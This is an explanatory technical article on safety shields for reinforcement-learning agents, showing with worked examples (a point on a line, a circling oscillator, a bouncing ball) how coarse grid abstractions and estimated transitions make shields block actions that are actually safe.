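# How coarse models make safety shields block safe actions

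## What a shield is and how it is computed from a simplified model

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards based on the results, and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. A shield is a safety filter that, in each state of the environment, restricts the agent to actions that keep some safety property true. For example, a shielded delivery drone can try out routes freely, except for moves that could crash it into a building.

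Engineers usually compute a shield in advance from a simplified, finite model of the environment. A coarse model treats different situations as the same, so the shield blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones. If the model is coarse enough, the shield can leave the agent with no actions at all. Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed shields in 2015 for systems that react to a stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents.

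### The agent, its environment and the safety property

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each such transition. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state, chooses an action, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a new state. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

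That objective doesn't rule out unsafe behaviour. A designer can subtract a penalty for it, but the agent has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested penalties from 0 to 1,000 on several control problems. Larger penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

Research on shielding therefore keeps safety separate from reward. In the simplest case, a safety property is a set $\varphi$ of safe states, and a run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ is safe if every state in it belongs to $\varphi$. In one control problem from the 2023 paper, an agent decides every tenth of a second whether to hit a bouncing ball. Each hit carries a penalty of 1 and has an effect only if the ball is at least four metres up. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, and the unsafe states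 are those in which the ball lies almost still on the ground. The agent must avoid these states with as few hits as possible. Properties that involve time, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", can be expressed the same way if the state also records how long the valve has been open.

A system can reach a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but no action can prevent an accident. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal happens. A shield must therefore block every action that leads to such a state, even if the accident is still far off.

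The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" are used in two ways. Brorholt and colleagues distinguish them by when they act. Their pre-shield restricts the agent to allowed actions while it learns, and their post-shield only corrects an already trained agent, replacing forbidden actions with allowed ones. Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish them by position. Their shield either comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions, or comes after it and overrules unsafe choices, and both versions can run during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, also distinguishes them by position. A pre-shield can be implemented as a simple yes/no mask over the list of actions at every training step, as in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

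Whether a shield is applied during or after training affects performance. In a cruise-control problem, Brorholt and colleagues found an average cost of 6,912 for the pre-shielded agent and 11,371 for a post-shielded one, which had learned behavior that the shield then overrode. But if a pre-shield wrongly forbids a safe action, the agent never tries that action and never learns its value.

### Turning the environment into a game on a grid

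A continuous state space has infinitely many states, and in general no algorithm can compute a safe strategy for it directly. The usual solution is an abstraction, a finite model in which one abstract state stands for many real ones. The most common abstraction is a grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) concisely describes the construction.

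The designer first cuts the state space into rectangular cells of equal size. The width of the cells is the granularity of the grid. For the bouncing ball, one cell might hold all states with a height between 5 and 5.5 metres and a velocity between 2 and 2.5 metres per second. Next come the transitions. The model contains an arrow from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ whenever at least one state in $C$ can reach at least one state in $C'$ in one step:

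$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \exists s \in C,\ \exists s' \in C' \text{ such that } a \text{ can lead from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

The simplified model has an arrow from $C$ to $C'$ if any state in $C$ can reach $C'$, even when almost all of $C$ cannot. The arrows also do not show probabilities, so a rare outcome gets the same arrow as a near-certain one.

The arrows define a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent chooses an action, and the opponent chooses any cell that an arrow for that action leads to. The agent loses as soon as play enters a cell that is not wholly inside $\varphi$, and wins if play continues forever without doing so. The opponent is only a mathematical device. A strategy that wins against every choice the opponent could make also wins against whichever one the real system produces.

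Solving the game means finding the safe cells, the largest set of cells from which some action always leads back into the set. Written as an equation, it is the largest set $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ with

$$\mathcal{C}_\varphi = \{C : C \subseteq \varphi\} \cap \{C : \exists a\ \forall C'\ (C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi)\}.$$

The unknown set stands on both sides, so the algorithm finds it by elimination:

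1. Start with all cells that lie wholly inside $\varphi$.
2. Strike out every cell in which each action has at least one arrow leaving the current set.
3. Repeat step 2, because each removal may strand further cells, until a pass removes nothing.

Because there are finitely many cells, this procedure must stop, and the cells that remain form the largest solution. The overview in *Communications of the ACM* runs the same procedure in the opposite direction, by growing the set of dangerous states. Its example is a drone on a small map, where wind from the southwest may push the drone diagonally. From one square next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, and in both cases the wind can carry it into the wall. The first pass marks that square as dangerous. The second pass marks the squares from which bad wind can force a crash within two steps, and the third marks those from which it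 can do so within three.

The shield then allows, in each safe cell, exactly the actions whose arrows all stay among the safe cells:

$$\sigma(C) = \{a : \forall C'\ (C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi)\}.$$

At run time, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state and returns that cell's allowed actions, so it treats all states in the cell alike. For the bouncing ball, the shield appears to restrict the player only mildly. In most cells either both actions are safe or neither is, and the player must hit in only a small region. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure, using the same equations with a separate cell width for each dimension.

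### Soundness carries over, and its converse does not

A shield is sound if the actions it allows are safe in the real system and not only in the model. The grid construction is provably sound. If a strategy is safe on the cells, then the strategy that gives every state the actions of its cell is safe on all states inside the safe cells. When the system takes an allowed action from a state in a safe cell $C$, it moves to a state in some cell $C'$. Because this move is possible, the model has an arrow from $C$ to $C'$ for that action. All arrows of an allowed action end in safe cells, so $C'$ is safe, lies inside $\varphi$ and has an allowed action of its own. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

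The proof requires the model to be an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every real behaviour and perhaps some that cannot occur. If an arrow is missing, the proof fails. For complicated dynamics, the exact arrows are often infeasible to compute, so Brorholt and colleagues (2023) estimated them by simulating from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. On the bouncing ball, with cells of width 0.02 and two points per dimension, their tests found an unsafe run. With four or more points per dimension, they found none in a million episodes with a randomly acting agent. This is strong statistical evidence of safety, but not a proof.

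The converse of the theorem is false, because a safe strategy may exist for the states when none exists for the cells. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate this in their 2024 paper with a point that circles the origin of a plane, around a disc-shaped obstacle. The system has only one action, and a point that starts outside the disc always stays the same distance from the centre. Yet on a grid with cells of width 1, the elimination procedure removes every cell. Each cell contains some state that leads to a cell already removed, and these transitions link into paths to the obstacle that no real trajectory follows. A finer grid could still yield a strategy.

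*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) studies shields that observe only the abstract state of a system with uncertain transition probabilities. It proves that its shield is sound on any finite safety abstraction. It also proves that an agent under the shield can earn nearly as much reward as under the best safe policy, but only if each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to a single sequence of real states. A system with random disturbances violates this condition if two possible outcomes of the same step fall in the same abstract state. The best policy may then act differently in two real states that the shield cannot distinguish, and nobody can certify that policy as safe without knowing more about the real dynamics.

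### Permissive relative to which model?

A filter that blocked every action would be sound, because it would never let harm through. A shield is therefore also judged by its permissiveness, which is how many of the truly safe actions it allows. The formula for $\sigma$ gives what the literature calls the most permissive shield, the one that allows every action provably safe in the given model. This shield can still block actions that are safe in the real system if the model is too coarse to prove them safe.

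*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties of shields. A shield is strongly safe if it turns every policy into a safe one, and strongly permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. Classical shields, which tolerate no risk, have both properties. For shields that accept a small probability of harm, the paper proves that no construction can achieve both in every MDP. Both properties refer to the MDP from which the designer computed the shield, and the paper describes the blocked actions as unsafe "within the assumed model".

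Alshiekh and colleagues call their version minimum interference, meaning that the shield "forbids actions only if they could endanger safe system behavior". Their theorem is narrower: among shields that must enforce the specification on *all* MDPs that fit the abstraction, theirs interferes least. For any action the shield blocks, the proof uses the abstraction to build an MDP in which everything the abstraction permits happens with positive probability. This MDP fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in it the blocked action has a positive probability of leading to a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield therefore has to block the action, even though it may be harmless in the agent's actual environment.

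Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. After any switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would add 6 litres, and the level must stay below 100. If the pipe in fact never delivered more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would bring the level to at most 98 after three seconds. The shield would still block this, because its model allows for an inflow of up to 2 litres per second.

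The bouncing ball is a second example, in which one system can have two different shields. Uppaal Coshy needs bounds on the state space, and the user must decide whether a ball that leaves those bounds counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast. Otherwise, the shield allows the hit. Each shield is the most permissive one for its own model. The overview in *Communications of the ACM* lists as a merit that shields "do not hinder the execution of safe actions", but "safe" here has to mean safe in the model. A shield can block actions that are safe in the agent's actual environment, and with a coarse model it usually will.

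### Why designers start from coarse models

Designers use coarse models, even though these block some safe actions, partly because they don't know the exact dynamics. An exact shield requires the transition dynamics that bear on safety, a requirement that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe as seldom met in practice. The designer of the water tank, for example, knows only the bounds on the inflow. An abstraction lets the designer specify what is certain and leave the rest open. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it can be finite even when the real MDP is infinite or only approximately known.

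A shield sometimes needs very little information. In one experiment, a car learns to drive around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and its shield is told only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one. Some simplifications also don't make a shield block safe actions. For example, a drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address because neither affects collisions.

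Computing time also limits how fine the grid can be. Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of the graph of cells and arrows, and halving the cell width doubles the number of cells once for every dimension. For the bouncing ball, which has two dimensions, Brorholt and colleagues went from 900,000 cells at width 0.02 to 3.6 million at width 0.01, and the computing time with four sample points per dimension rose from about two minutes to nineteen. For cruise control, halving the width increased the count from 190,000 cells to 1.5 million. Both are small problems by engineering standards. The 2024 paper by Brorholt and colleagues states that a coarse grid is rarely sufficient and a fine one is typically infeasible to compute.

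## How grouping states into grid cells blocks safe actions

A grid shield treats all states in a cell alike, so it can allow an action there only if the action is safe from every one of them. In a narrow cell, nearly the same actions are safe from every state, but in a wide cell, an action can be safe at one end and dangerous at the other. The shield then has to block that action in the whole cell, including the states where it is safe.

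Even if the designer knows the system's dynamics perfectly and every transition in the model is exact, the shield will still block safe actions. It can do so in three ways.

### Three ways to lose a safe action

The elimination procedure starts from the cells that lie wholly inside the safe set, so it discards a cell even if only a small part of it is unsafe. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a vehicle that must stay at least 5 units away from an obstacle at (25, 25) on a floor of 50 by 40 units. The paper divides each side of the floor into ten pieces. The forbidden disc has an area of about 78.5 square units, but it overlaps six cells of 20 square units each, so a shield on this grid would close off 120 square units, about a third of which is safe. Halving both cell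 widths would reduce the closed area to 100 square units.

The shield can also block safe actions in a cell that lies wholly inside the safe set, because an action that is dangerous from one point in the cell is blocked from every point in it. Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, give two reasons why one action can lead from one cell to several. Two points in the same cell may end up in different cells, and outside disturbances may push the system off its course. Smaller cells help only with the first problem. If a gust can throw a drone two metres sideways, it can do so whatever the cell size, and a shield that blocks a move for that reason is right to block it.

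The third loss spreads from cell to cell. Once the procedure has discarded a cell, entering it counts as losing the game, even at the harmless states inside it. The procedure then removes every action with an arrow into that cell from the cell where the arrow starts, which can leave more cells with no allowed action. An action removed this way may be safe from every point of its cell.

### A point that moves along a line

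A small example, not taken from any paper, shows how many safe actions each of these blocks. Readers can check its arithmetic by hand.

A point $x$ lies in the interval $[0,4)$. At every step the agent moves it by $+0.4$ or $-0.4$, and leaving the interval is unsafe. From every point in the interval, at least one move stays inside, so a move is truly safe exactly when it does not leave the interval. Moving right is safe from every $x$ below 3.6, and moving left is safe from every $x$ of at least 0.4. Each of these ranges is 3.6 long, so the truly safe pairs of state and action have a total length of 7.2. A shield's permissiveness is the share of this length that it allows.

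Now lay a grid over the interval, with the first cell starting at 0.

| Cell width | Number of cells | Length allowed | Share of the truly safe 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 56% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 7.2 | 100% |

With a single cell of width 4, a move to the right takes some points in the cell out of the interval, and a move to the left takes others out. The shield must therefore block both moves for the whole cell. That leaves the only cell with no allowed action, so the shield is empty, even though every point in the interval has at least one safe move.

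With two cells, the shield blocks moving left in $[0,2)$ and moving right in $[2,4)$. The agent is safe, but it can only move towards the middle and then back and forth there, which is a serious handicap if the reward lies near one of the walls. With four cells, the shield blocks moving right only in $[3,4)$. This is still too strict, because the agent could safely move right from points between 3 and 3.6.

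One formula covers every row. Next to each wall there is a strip of width 0.4 from which the move towards the wall is truly dangerous. The shield rounds this strip up to a whole number of cells. For a cell width $w$ that divides the interval evenly, the allowed share is

$$1 - \frac{w\lceil 0.4/w\rceil - 0.4}{3.6},$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up to the next whole number. The numerator is the excess, the part of the blocked strip that is in fact safe. At width 1 it is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and $0.6/3.6$ is the missing 17%.

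All of these losses come from single dangerous points. The grid has boundaries at exactly 0 and 4, so no cell extends past the interval. The procedure discards no cells except at width 4, so losses don't spread. Moving the grid changes that. If cells of width 1 are shifted by half a cell, the boundaries lie at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 4.5. The two end cells now extend past the interval, and the procedure discards them at once. This removes 0.6 of truly safe length at each end, 1.2 in total.

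The next pass blocks more safe moves. From the cell $[2.5,3.5)$, a move to the right ends between 2.9 and 3.9. All of these points are inside the interval, so the move is safe from every point in the cell. But the shield blocks it because some of these points lie in the end cell that the procedure has already discarded. The same happens on the left, and together the two blocked moves reduce the allowed length by another 2, to 4 out of 7.2, or 56%. This is no better than the unshifted grid with cells twice as wide.

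The position of the grid is therefore a design decision, like the width of its cells. Uppaal Coshy, the tool by Brorholt and colleagues, lets the user set where the grid begins by choosing an offset for each dimension.

### Splitting cells never removes an allowed action

In the table, every finer grid does better than the coarser one above it. Part of this pattern follows from a theorem that applies to any system, not only to points on a line. The theorem requires the refinement to be nested, meaning that every new cell lies inside one old cell. Halving the cell width without moving the grid is a nested refinement, but going from width 0.5 to width 0.4 is not, because the new cell $[0.4,0.8)$ lies partly in the old cell $[0,0.5)$ and partly in $[0.5,1)$.

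By the theorem, if the transitions are exact and the fine grid is a nested refinement of the coarse one, the fine shield allows every action $a$ that the coarse shield allows in the same state. For the proof, let $D$ be a fine cell and $\bar D$ the coarse cell that contains it.

1. Every arrow between fine cells has a counterpart between coarse cells. An arrow $D \xrightarrow{a} D'$ exists only if some state $s$ in $D$ can reach some state $s'$ in $D'$. But $s$ also lies in $\bar D$, and $s'$ also lies in $\bar D'$, so there is an arrow $\bar D \xrightarrow{a} \bar D'$.
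2. Let $V$ be the set of all fine cells that lie inside safe coarse cells. Each cell $D$ in $V$ lies wholly inside the safe set $\varphi$, because $\bar D$ does. The coarse cell $\bar D$ also has an action whose arrows all end in safe coarse cells. By step 1, the arrows of the same action from $D$ all end in $V$.
3. The elimination procedure on the fine grid therefore never discards a cell of $V$. Before it discarded the first one, all of $V$ would still be there, and every cell in $V$ has an action that stays in $V$. So all cells of $V$ are safe cells of the fine grid.
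4. Suppose the coarse shield allows $a$ in a safe cell $C$, and $D$ is a fine cell inside $C$. The arrows of $a$ from $C$ all end in safe coarse cells, so by step 1 the arrows of $a$ from $D$ all end in $V$. By step 3, these are safe fine cells, and the fine shield allows $a$ in $D$.

*Quantitative Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2018) uses the same notion of refinement, in which every block of the old partition is a union of blocks of the new one. The paper replaces a large game with two smaller ones that bound its value from below and above, and it requires these bounds to move closer together whenever the partition is refined.

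The whole proof depends on step 1. Exact transitions guarantee it, but designers often cannot compute them. Hsu and colleagues, who work with several grids at once, explicitly assume this step instead. If a set of fine cells lies inside a set of coarse cells, the computed successors of the fine set must lie inside the computed successors of the coarse set. They note that many numerical methods satisfy this condition, including their own. If an estimate violates it, splitting a cell can create a new arrow, and the theorem no longer applies.

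The theorem also assumes that the grids describe the same system, with the same time between decisions. In Hsu and colleagues' work, each grid has cells twice as wide as the next finer one and holds each action for twice as long. The cells are nested, but an arrow on the coarse grid might describe where the system is after two seconds, while an arrow on the fine grid describes where it is after one. Neither set of arrows follows from the other, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the usual refinement relation between the grids is missing.

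The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a finer grid lets the shield allow more safe actions. In the moving-point example, repeatedly halving the cells gives widths of 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the shield allows 0%, 56%, 83%, 97%, 97%, 97% and 99% of safe actions. Going from 8 cells to 32 gains nothing. Halving never reaches 100%, because a perfect shield needs a cell boundary at exactly 0.4, and repeated halving of 4 never produces one. A grid with cells of width 0.4 has this boundary and needs only ten cells.

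### A finer grid can be worse

A designer who starts with a grid width of 0.4 might switch to 0.25 to be cautious. That raises the number of cells from 10 to 16 and lowers the share of allowed actions from 100% to 97%.

Moving right is safe from points below 3.6 and dangerous from points above it. On the grid of width 0.4, 3.6 is also a boundary between two cells, but on the grid of width 0.25 it falls inside the cell $[3.5,3.75)$. The shield therefore blocks the move for the whole cell, including the points between 3.5 and 3.6, where it is safe. The same happens with moves to the left at 0.4. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the two grids are not nested. Splitting each cell of width 0.4 in half would have kept the 100%.

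The mismatch also affects the number of arrows. On the grid of width 0.4, a move takes each cell exactly onto its neighbour, so every allowed action has a single arrow. On the grid of width 0.25, a moved cell overlaps two others, and the opponent in the game can choose between them, although the real system has no such choice. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues describe this as the general weakness of grids, which often fit the dynamics poorly. The poor fit creates many transitions, which make the resulting strategy too cautious. *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (2017) presents a method that estimates how many transitions each abstract state will have for given cell widths and chooses the widths that minimise the expected number. With fewer arrows, there are fewer ways for an action to be blocked, though the count alone does not show whether the remaining arrows lead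 to unsafe cells.

In the moving-point example, misalignment causes only a small loss. The blocked strip at each wall is wider than the truly dangerous one by less than one cell, so the loss is at most 7% at cell width 0.25 and shrinks as the cells do. A grid of a hundred cells will do well wherever its boundaries fall. The example is also easy to design a grid for because the step always has the same length. A falling ball covers a different distance at every speed, so no single cell width can match all of them.

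Misalignment makes it risky to compare two grids by cell width alone. If a shield gets worse after a refinement that was not nested, the cause may be where the new boundaries fell. Halving the cells in place avoids this problem when the transitions are exact.

### How the loss can reach every cell

In the moving-point example, the agent can always step away from the wall, which keeps the loss from spreading far. Brorholt and colleagues use the circling point from the previous section, where the agent has no such escape, to show how the elimination procedure produces an empty shield.

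The state space is the square $[-2,2)\times[-2,2)$. The point moves around the origin like a frictionless oscillator (physicists call the system a harmonic oscillator), and the controller acts every 1.2 time units. In that time the point turns clockwise by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.93 \\ -0.93 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

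The only action does nothing, and it is truly safe from every starting point outside the disc-shaped obstacle at the origin. If the disc's radius is below 1, these points make up more than 80% of the square.

Cells of width 1 divide the square into 16: four around the origin, eight along the sides and four in the corners. Brorholt and colleagues show the first marking of the cells and the empty result. The passes in between can be worked out from the matrix.

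At the start, the disc overlaps all four central cells, and the procedure discards them. These cells also contain safe states, because the disc does not fill them completely.

The first pass discards all eight side cells. For example, the cell with $x$ between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 1 contains the point $(1.2, 0.5)$, which moves to about $(0.90, -0.94)$, in a central cell. The side cell therefore has an arrow to a discarded cell, and since there is only one action, the side cell must be discarded too. Yet the new position is still 1.3 away from the origin, so it is outside the disc, in a corner of the central cell that the disc doesn't cover. The side cell just below is discarded for the same reason, because its point $(1.02, -0.05)$ moves to about $(0.32, -0.97)$. The other six side cells are quarter turns of these two, so the same argument applies to them.

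The second pass removes the four corner cells. The point $(1.2, 1.2)$ moves to about $(1.55, -0.68)$, which lies in a side cell that the procedure has just discarded. The other corners again follow by symmetry. After two passes, the shield allows no action in any state.

The loss of the corner cells is the most striking, because a point that starts in a corner can never reach the centre. Every point in a corner cell is at least $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ away from the origin, and no point in the central cells is farther away than that. Yet the model contains a path from the corner cell to the side cell to the central cell. Each move is possible for some point in its starting cell, but no trajectory makes both moves in a row. The path exists in the model because, between the two steps, the opponent in the game can replace the point that arrived in the side cell with any other point in the same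 cell.

Peper and colleagues describe a test that detects such impossible paths. It moves all points in the path's first cell one step and keeps only those that land in the second cell. It repeats this along the path, and if no points remain at some stage, no real trajectory follows the path. On the path from the corner to the centre, points remain after the first step but none after the second. They then split cells along the path until the path disappears from the model.

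Brorholt and colleagues think smaller cells could solve the oscillator's problem, since only the positions at the discrete decision times matter. This looks too optimistic for exact transitions, and a short geometric argument shows why.

No set of cells can survive, however fine the grid is. If one did, a point starting in one of its cells would stay in the set forever, turning by 1.2 radians at every step. Because 1.2 is not a rational multiple of $\pi$, the point would over time come arbitrarily close to every spot on its circle, so the surviving cells, with their edges included, would contain the whole circle. No surviving cell could reach inside the smallest circle they contain, since otherwise they would contain a smaller one. But a rectangle that contains two points of a circle also contains the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. Each surviving cell would therefore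 touch the smallest circle in at most one point, and a finite number of cells could not cover it.

The argument does not cover points more than 2 away from the origin. These points leave the square at some steps, so cells in the far corners of a fine grid might survive if the designer counts leaving the square as harmless. A method that estimates the arrows from sample points might also keep some cells because it misses arrows. For every other state, refinement alone does not help. Grid shields for the oscillator therefore lack the property that *Quantitative Analysis of Smart Contracts* calls completeness in the limit, which requires abstractions to approximate the true value of the game when their partitions are fine enough.

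The oscillator's point stays the same distance from the disc-shaped obstacle, but each step on the grid can add an error of up to the size of a cell to its position. Over many steps, the opponent can accumulate these errors until the point appears to hit the obstacle. Using distance from the origin as one of the grid's axes removes the problem.

An action that moves away from the obstacle can make up for the grid's imprecision, but only if it gains enough distance per step. The same 2024 paper extends the oscillator to a satellite with three actions: fly ahead, move in and move out. Moving in or out changes the satellite's distance from the centre by 1% per step, and a step now lasts only 0.05 time units. On a grid of 176,400 cells, the shield still marks a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying ahead and moving out are both safe there. The cell size probably explains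 this. If the grid covers the same square as before, each cell is a little under 0.01 wide. At a distance of 0.5 from the centre, moving out gains 0.005, about half a cell, and the opponent can cancel that gain by picking a less favourable point in the next cell.

Since the errors add up with every step, a grid can be good enough for a short prediction but useless for a long one. Brorholt and colleagues observed this on the cart-pole problem, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The shield has to keep the pole within about 12 degrees of upright. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells for the pole's angle and angular velocity, the elimination procedure discards every cell. When they stopped it after three steps, it left a safe region with roughly the same boundaries as a completed shield on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The shortened procedure guarantees safety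 for only three steps, so its result cannot serve as the shield.

An experiment on a voltage converter separates the spreading from the other losses more clearly. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of using several grids at once, with cells 0.0005 wide on the finest grid and twice as wide on each coarser one. The older method runs the elimination procedure to the end on each grid separately, so coarse cells survive only if the system can be kept safe using that grid's cells alone. No cells survived on the fifth grid, whose cells are 0.008 wide, or on any coarser grid. The newer method runs one pass on each grid in turn and pools the survivors, so a coarse cell can also survive if its arrows lead to places found safe on finer grids.

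The newer method kept coarse cells up to the seventh grid, where they are 0.032 wide. In a run with six grids, cells from the two coarsest, 0.008 and 0.016 wide, covered most of the safe set. The older method could keep no cells of either size. Both methods used the same cell widths and time steps, so the older method had lost most of the coarse cells only because it had lost their neighbours.

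## How the estimate of where an action leads adds to the loss

The transitions for the moving point and the oscillator were exact because simple arithmetic gives the result of each action. For most systems, nobody can calculate the transitions exactly, so the designer has to estimate them. Errors in those estimates can make the shield block safe actions or allow dangerous ones, even if the cell width stays the same.

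The difficulty of the exact calculation depends on the system. It is easy for the random walk, a test problem in which a player must cover a distance of 1 before the clock reaches 1. Each action changes position and time by fixed amounts, give or take 0.04, so all outcomes of an action from one cell fill a rectangle. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, needed only a few additions to find the cells it overlaps.

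For the bouncing ball, Brorholt tried quantifier elimination, an algebraic technique that turns "some point in this cell can reach that cell" into a formula a computer can check. It worked for a ball in free flight, but when the ball might hit the ground during the step, the mathematics program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer. Brorholt and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a general procedure could solve the ball problem but might take doubly exponential time. If the dynamics contain trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable.

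### Too many arrows or too few

Designers estimate the arrows in two ways. Reachability analysis computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible successor, so the region also includes some points the system can never reach. Sampling simulates the system from a few points in the cell and records where it ends up, so it can miss successors.

The safety proof for grid shields still holds if there are extra arrows, but not if any are missing. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) calls this requirement a feedback refinement relation.

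Superfluous arrows still cost permissiveness. Suppose two models share a grid and one has all the arrows of the other plus some more. Every cell that survives the elimination procedure in the model with more arrows has an action that stays among the survivors. With fewer arrows that action still stays there, so the same cells survive in the other model too. Adding arrows therefore never adds an allowed action, and on any one grid

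$$\sigma_{\text{enclosed}}(C) \subseteq \sigma_{\text{exact}}(C) \subseteq \sigma_{\text{sampled}}(C),$$

provided the simulator is accurate. Wherever the two estimated shields agree, the exact shield for that grid must agree with them, even though nobody has computed it.

The example of a point on a line shows both errors. On the grid with cells of width 0.5, the exact shield allowed 97% of the truly safe moves. Suppose the designer can simulate only the centre of each cell, and knows only that one step at most doubles the distance between two points, when in fact the distance stays the same. From the cell $[3,3.5)$, a move to the right takes the centre from 3.25 to 3.65. Other points in the cell start up to 0.25 from the centre, so by this bound they could land up to 0.5 from 3.65, as far as 4.15, which is past the wall at 4. The shield therefore blocks the move, although no point in the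 cell can get beyond 3.9. The same happens at the other wall, and the allowed share drops to 83%, as low as on a grid with cells twice as wide.

A designer who instead simulates only the lower corner of each cell makes the opposite mistake. In the cell $[3.5,4)$, the corner moves from 3.5 to 3.9 and stays inside the interval. The shield then allows the move in the whole cell, but an agent at 3.7 leaves the interval. A second sample near the upper end of the cell would have prevented this.

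### Where an enclosure picks up its excess

*JuliaReach* (2019) introduced the reachability toolbox that Brorholt and colleagues used. The toolbox calculates with sets of states, mostly convex ones, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. For the bouncing ball, the team replaced each random quantity with the range of values it can take. The algorithm starts with a set that encloses all the ball's possible states. It divides the tenth of a second between decisions into short time steps and moves the set forward one step at a time, applying the bounce where the set touches the ground. The model has an arrow to every cell that overlaps the result.

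Some of the excess comes from the shapes used to enclose the reachable states. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) notes that reachability methods typically work with a specific class of sets, which can make the transitions less faithful. The length of the time step also matters, and *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (2020) measured its effect on a model of an electromechanical brake. Cutting the step from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ and then $10^{-9}$ seconds shrank the final enclosure in one variable from 13.7 to 1.37 and then 0.137, while the computing time rose from 0.23 seconds to 1.08 and then 17. When the controller's timing was slightly uncertain, the enclosure shrank only from 54.7 to 17.8 and then 16.6, presumably because most of the remaining spread was real variation in the brake's state.

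The estimate of where the ball goes is sensitive to the step length because the ball bounces. A ball that falls from four metres reaches the ground at 8.9 metres per second. In 0.002 seconds it covers about 0.018 metres, nearly two cells of width 0.01, so an algorithm that locates the impact only to within one such step spreads its estimate over extra cells. A step of 0.001 seconds keeps this spread below the width of one cell.

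More recent work tries to use short steps only where they are needed. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) lets the step length vary and compares this with fixed-step algorithms in JuliaReach. It deals with linear systems that evolve continuously, so it does not cover a ball that changes direction abruptly at the ground.

### What sampling overlooks

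Brorholt and colleagues simulate from $n^k$ starting points in each $k$-dimensional cell, using $n$ sample points per dimension. They call this the barbaric method, a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. Deshmukh (2019), in a talk on Maler's influence, described barbaric reachability as a search for techniques that work on general, real-world models.

The ball loses a random amount of speed at each bounce, and the 2023 paper simulates only the worst case, the bounce that loses the most. The later tool Uppaal Coshy has to handle any model a user writes, so Brorholt and colleagues let its simulator draw random outcomes and repeat each simulation a chosen number of times. They used 20 repetitions per point for two models whose outcomes vary widely, and they acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

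Even without randomness, a few points may not be enough, because a bounce stretches the cell. Take a ball at height $p$ that falls at speed $u$ and reaches the ground before the next decision. It lands at speed $s=\sqrt{u^2+2gp}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and keeps a fraction $\beta$ of that speed. After the full period $P$ its velocity is

$$v' = (1+\beta)s - u - gP.$$

When $s$ is near 8.9 metres per second and $\beta = 0.85$, the values of $v'$ from one cell spread over almost three cell widths. Two points per dimension give only four landing points, but the slanted shape they sample can touch more than four cells.

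To measure how much sampling misses, the 2023 paper drew $10^8$ random states of the ball, applied a random action to each, and counted how often the model contained the resulting transition. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, the model contained more than 99% of the transitions. Adding points increased this share more than narrowing the cells did.

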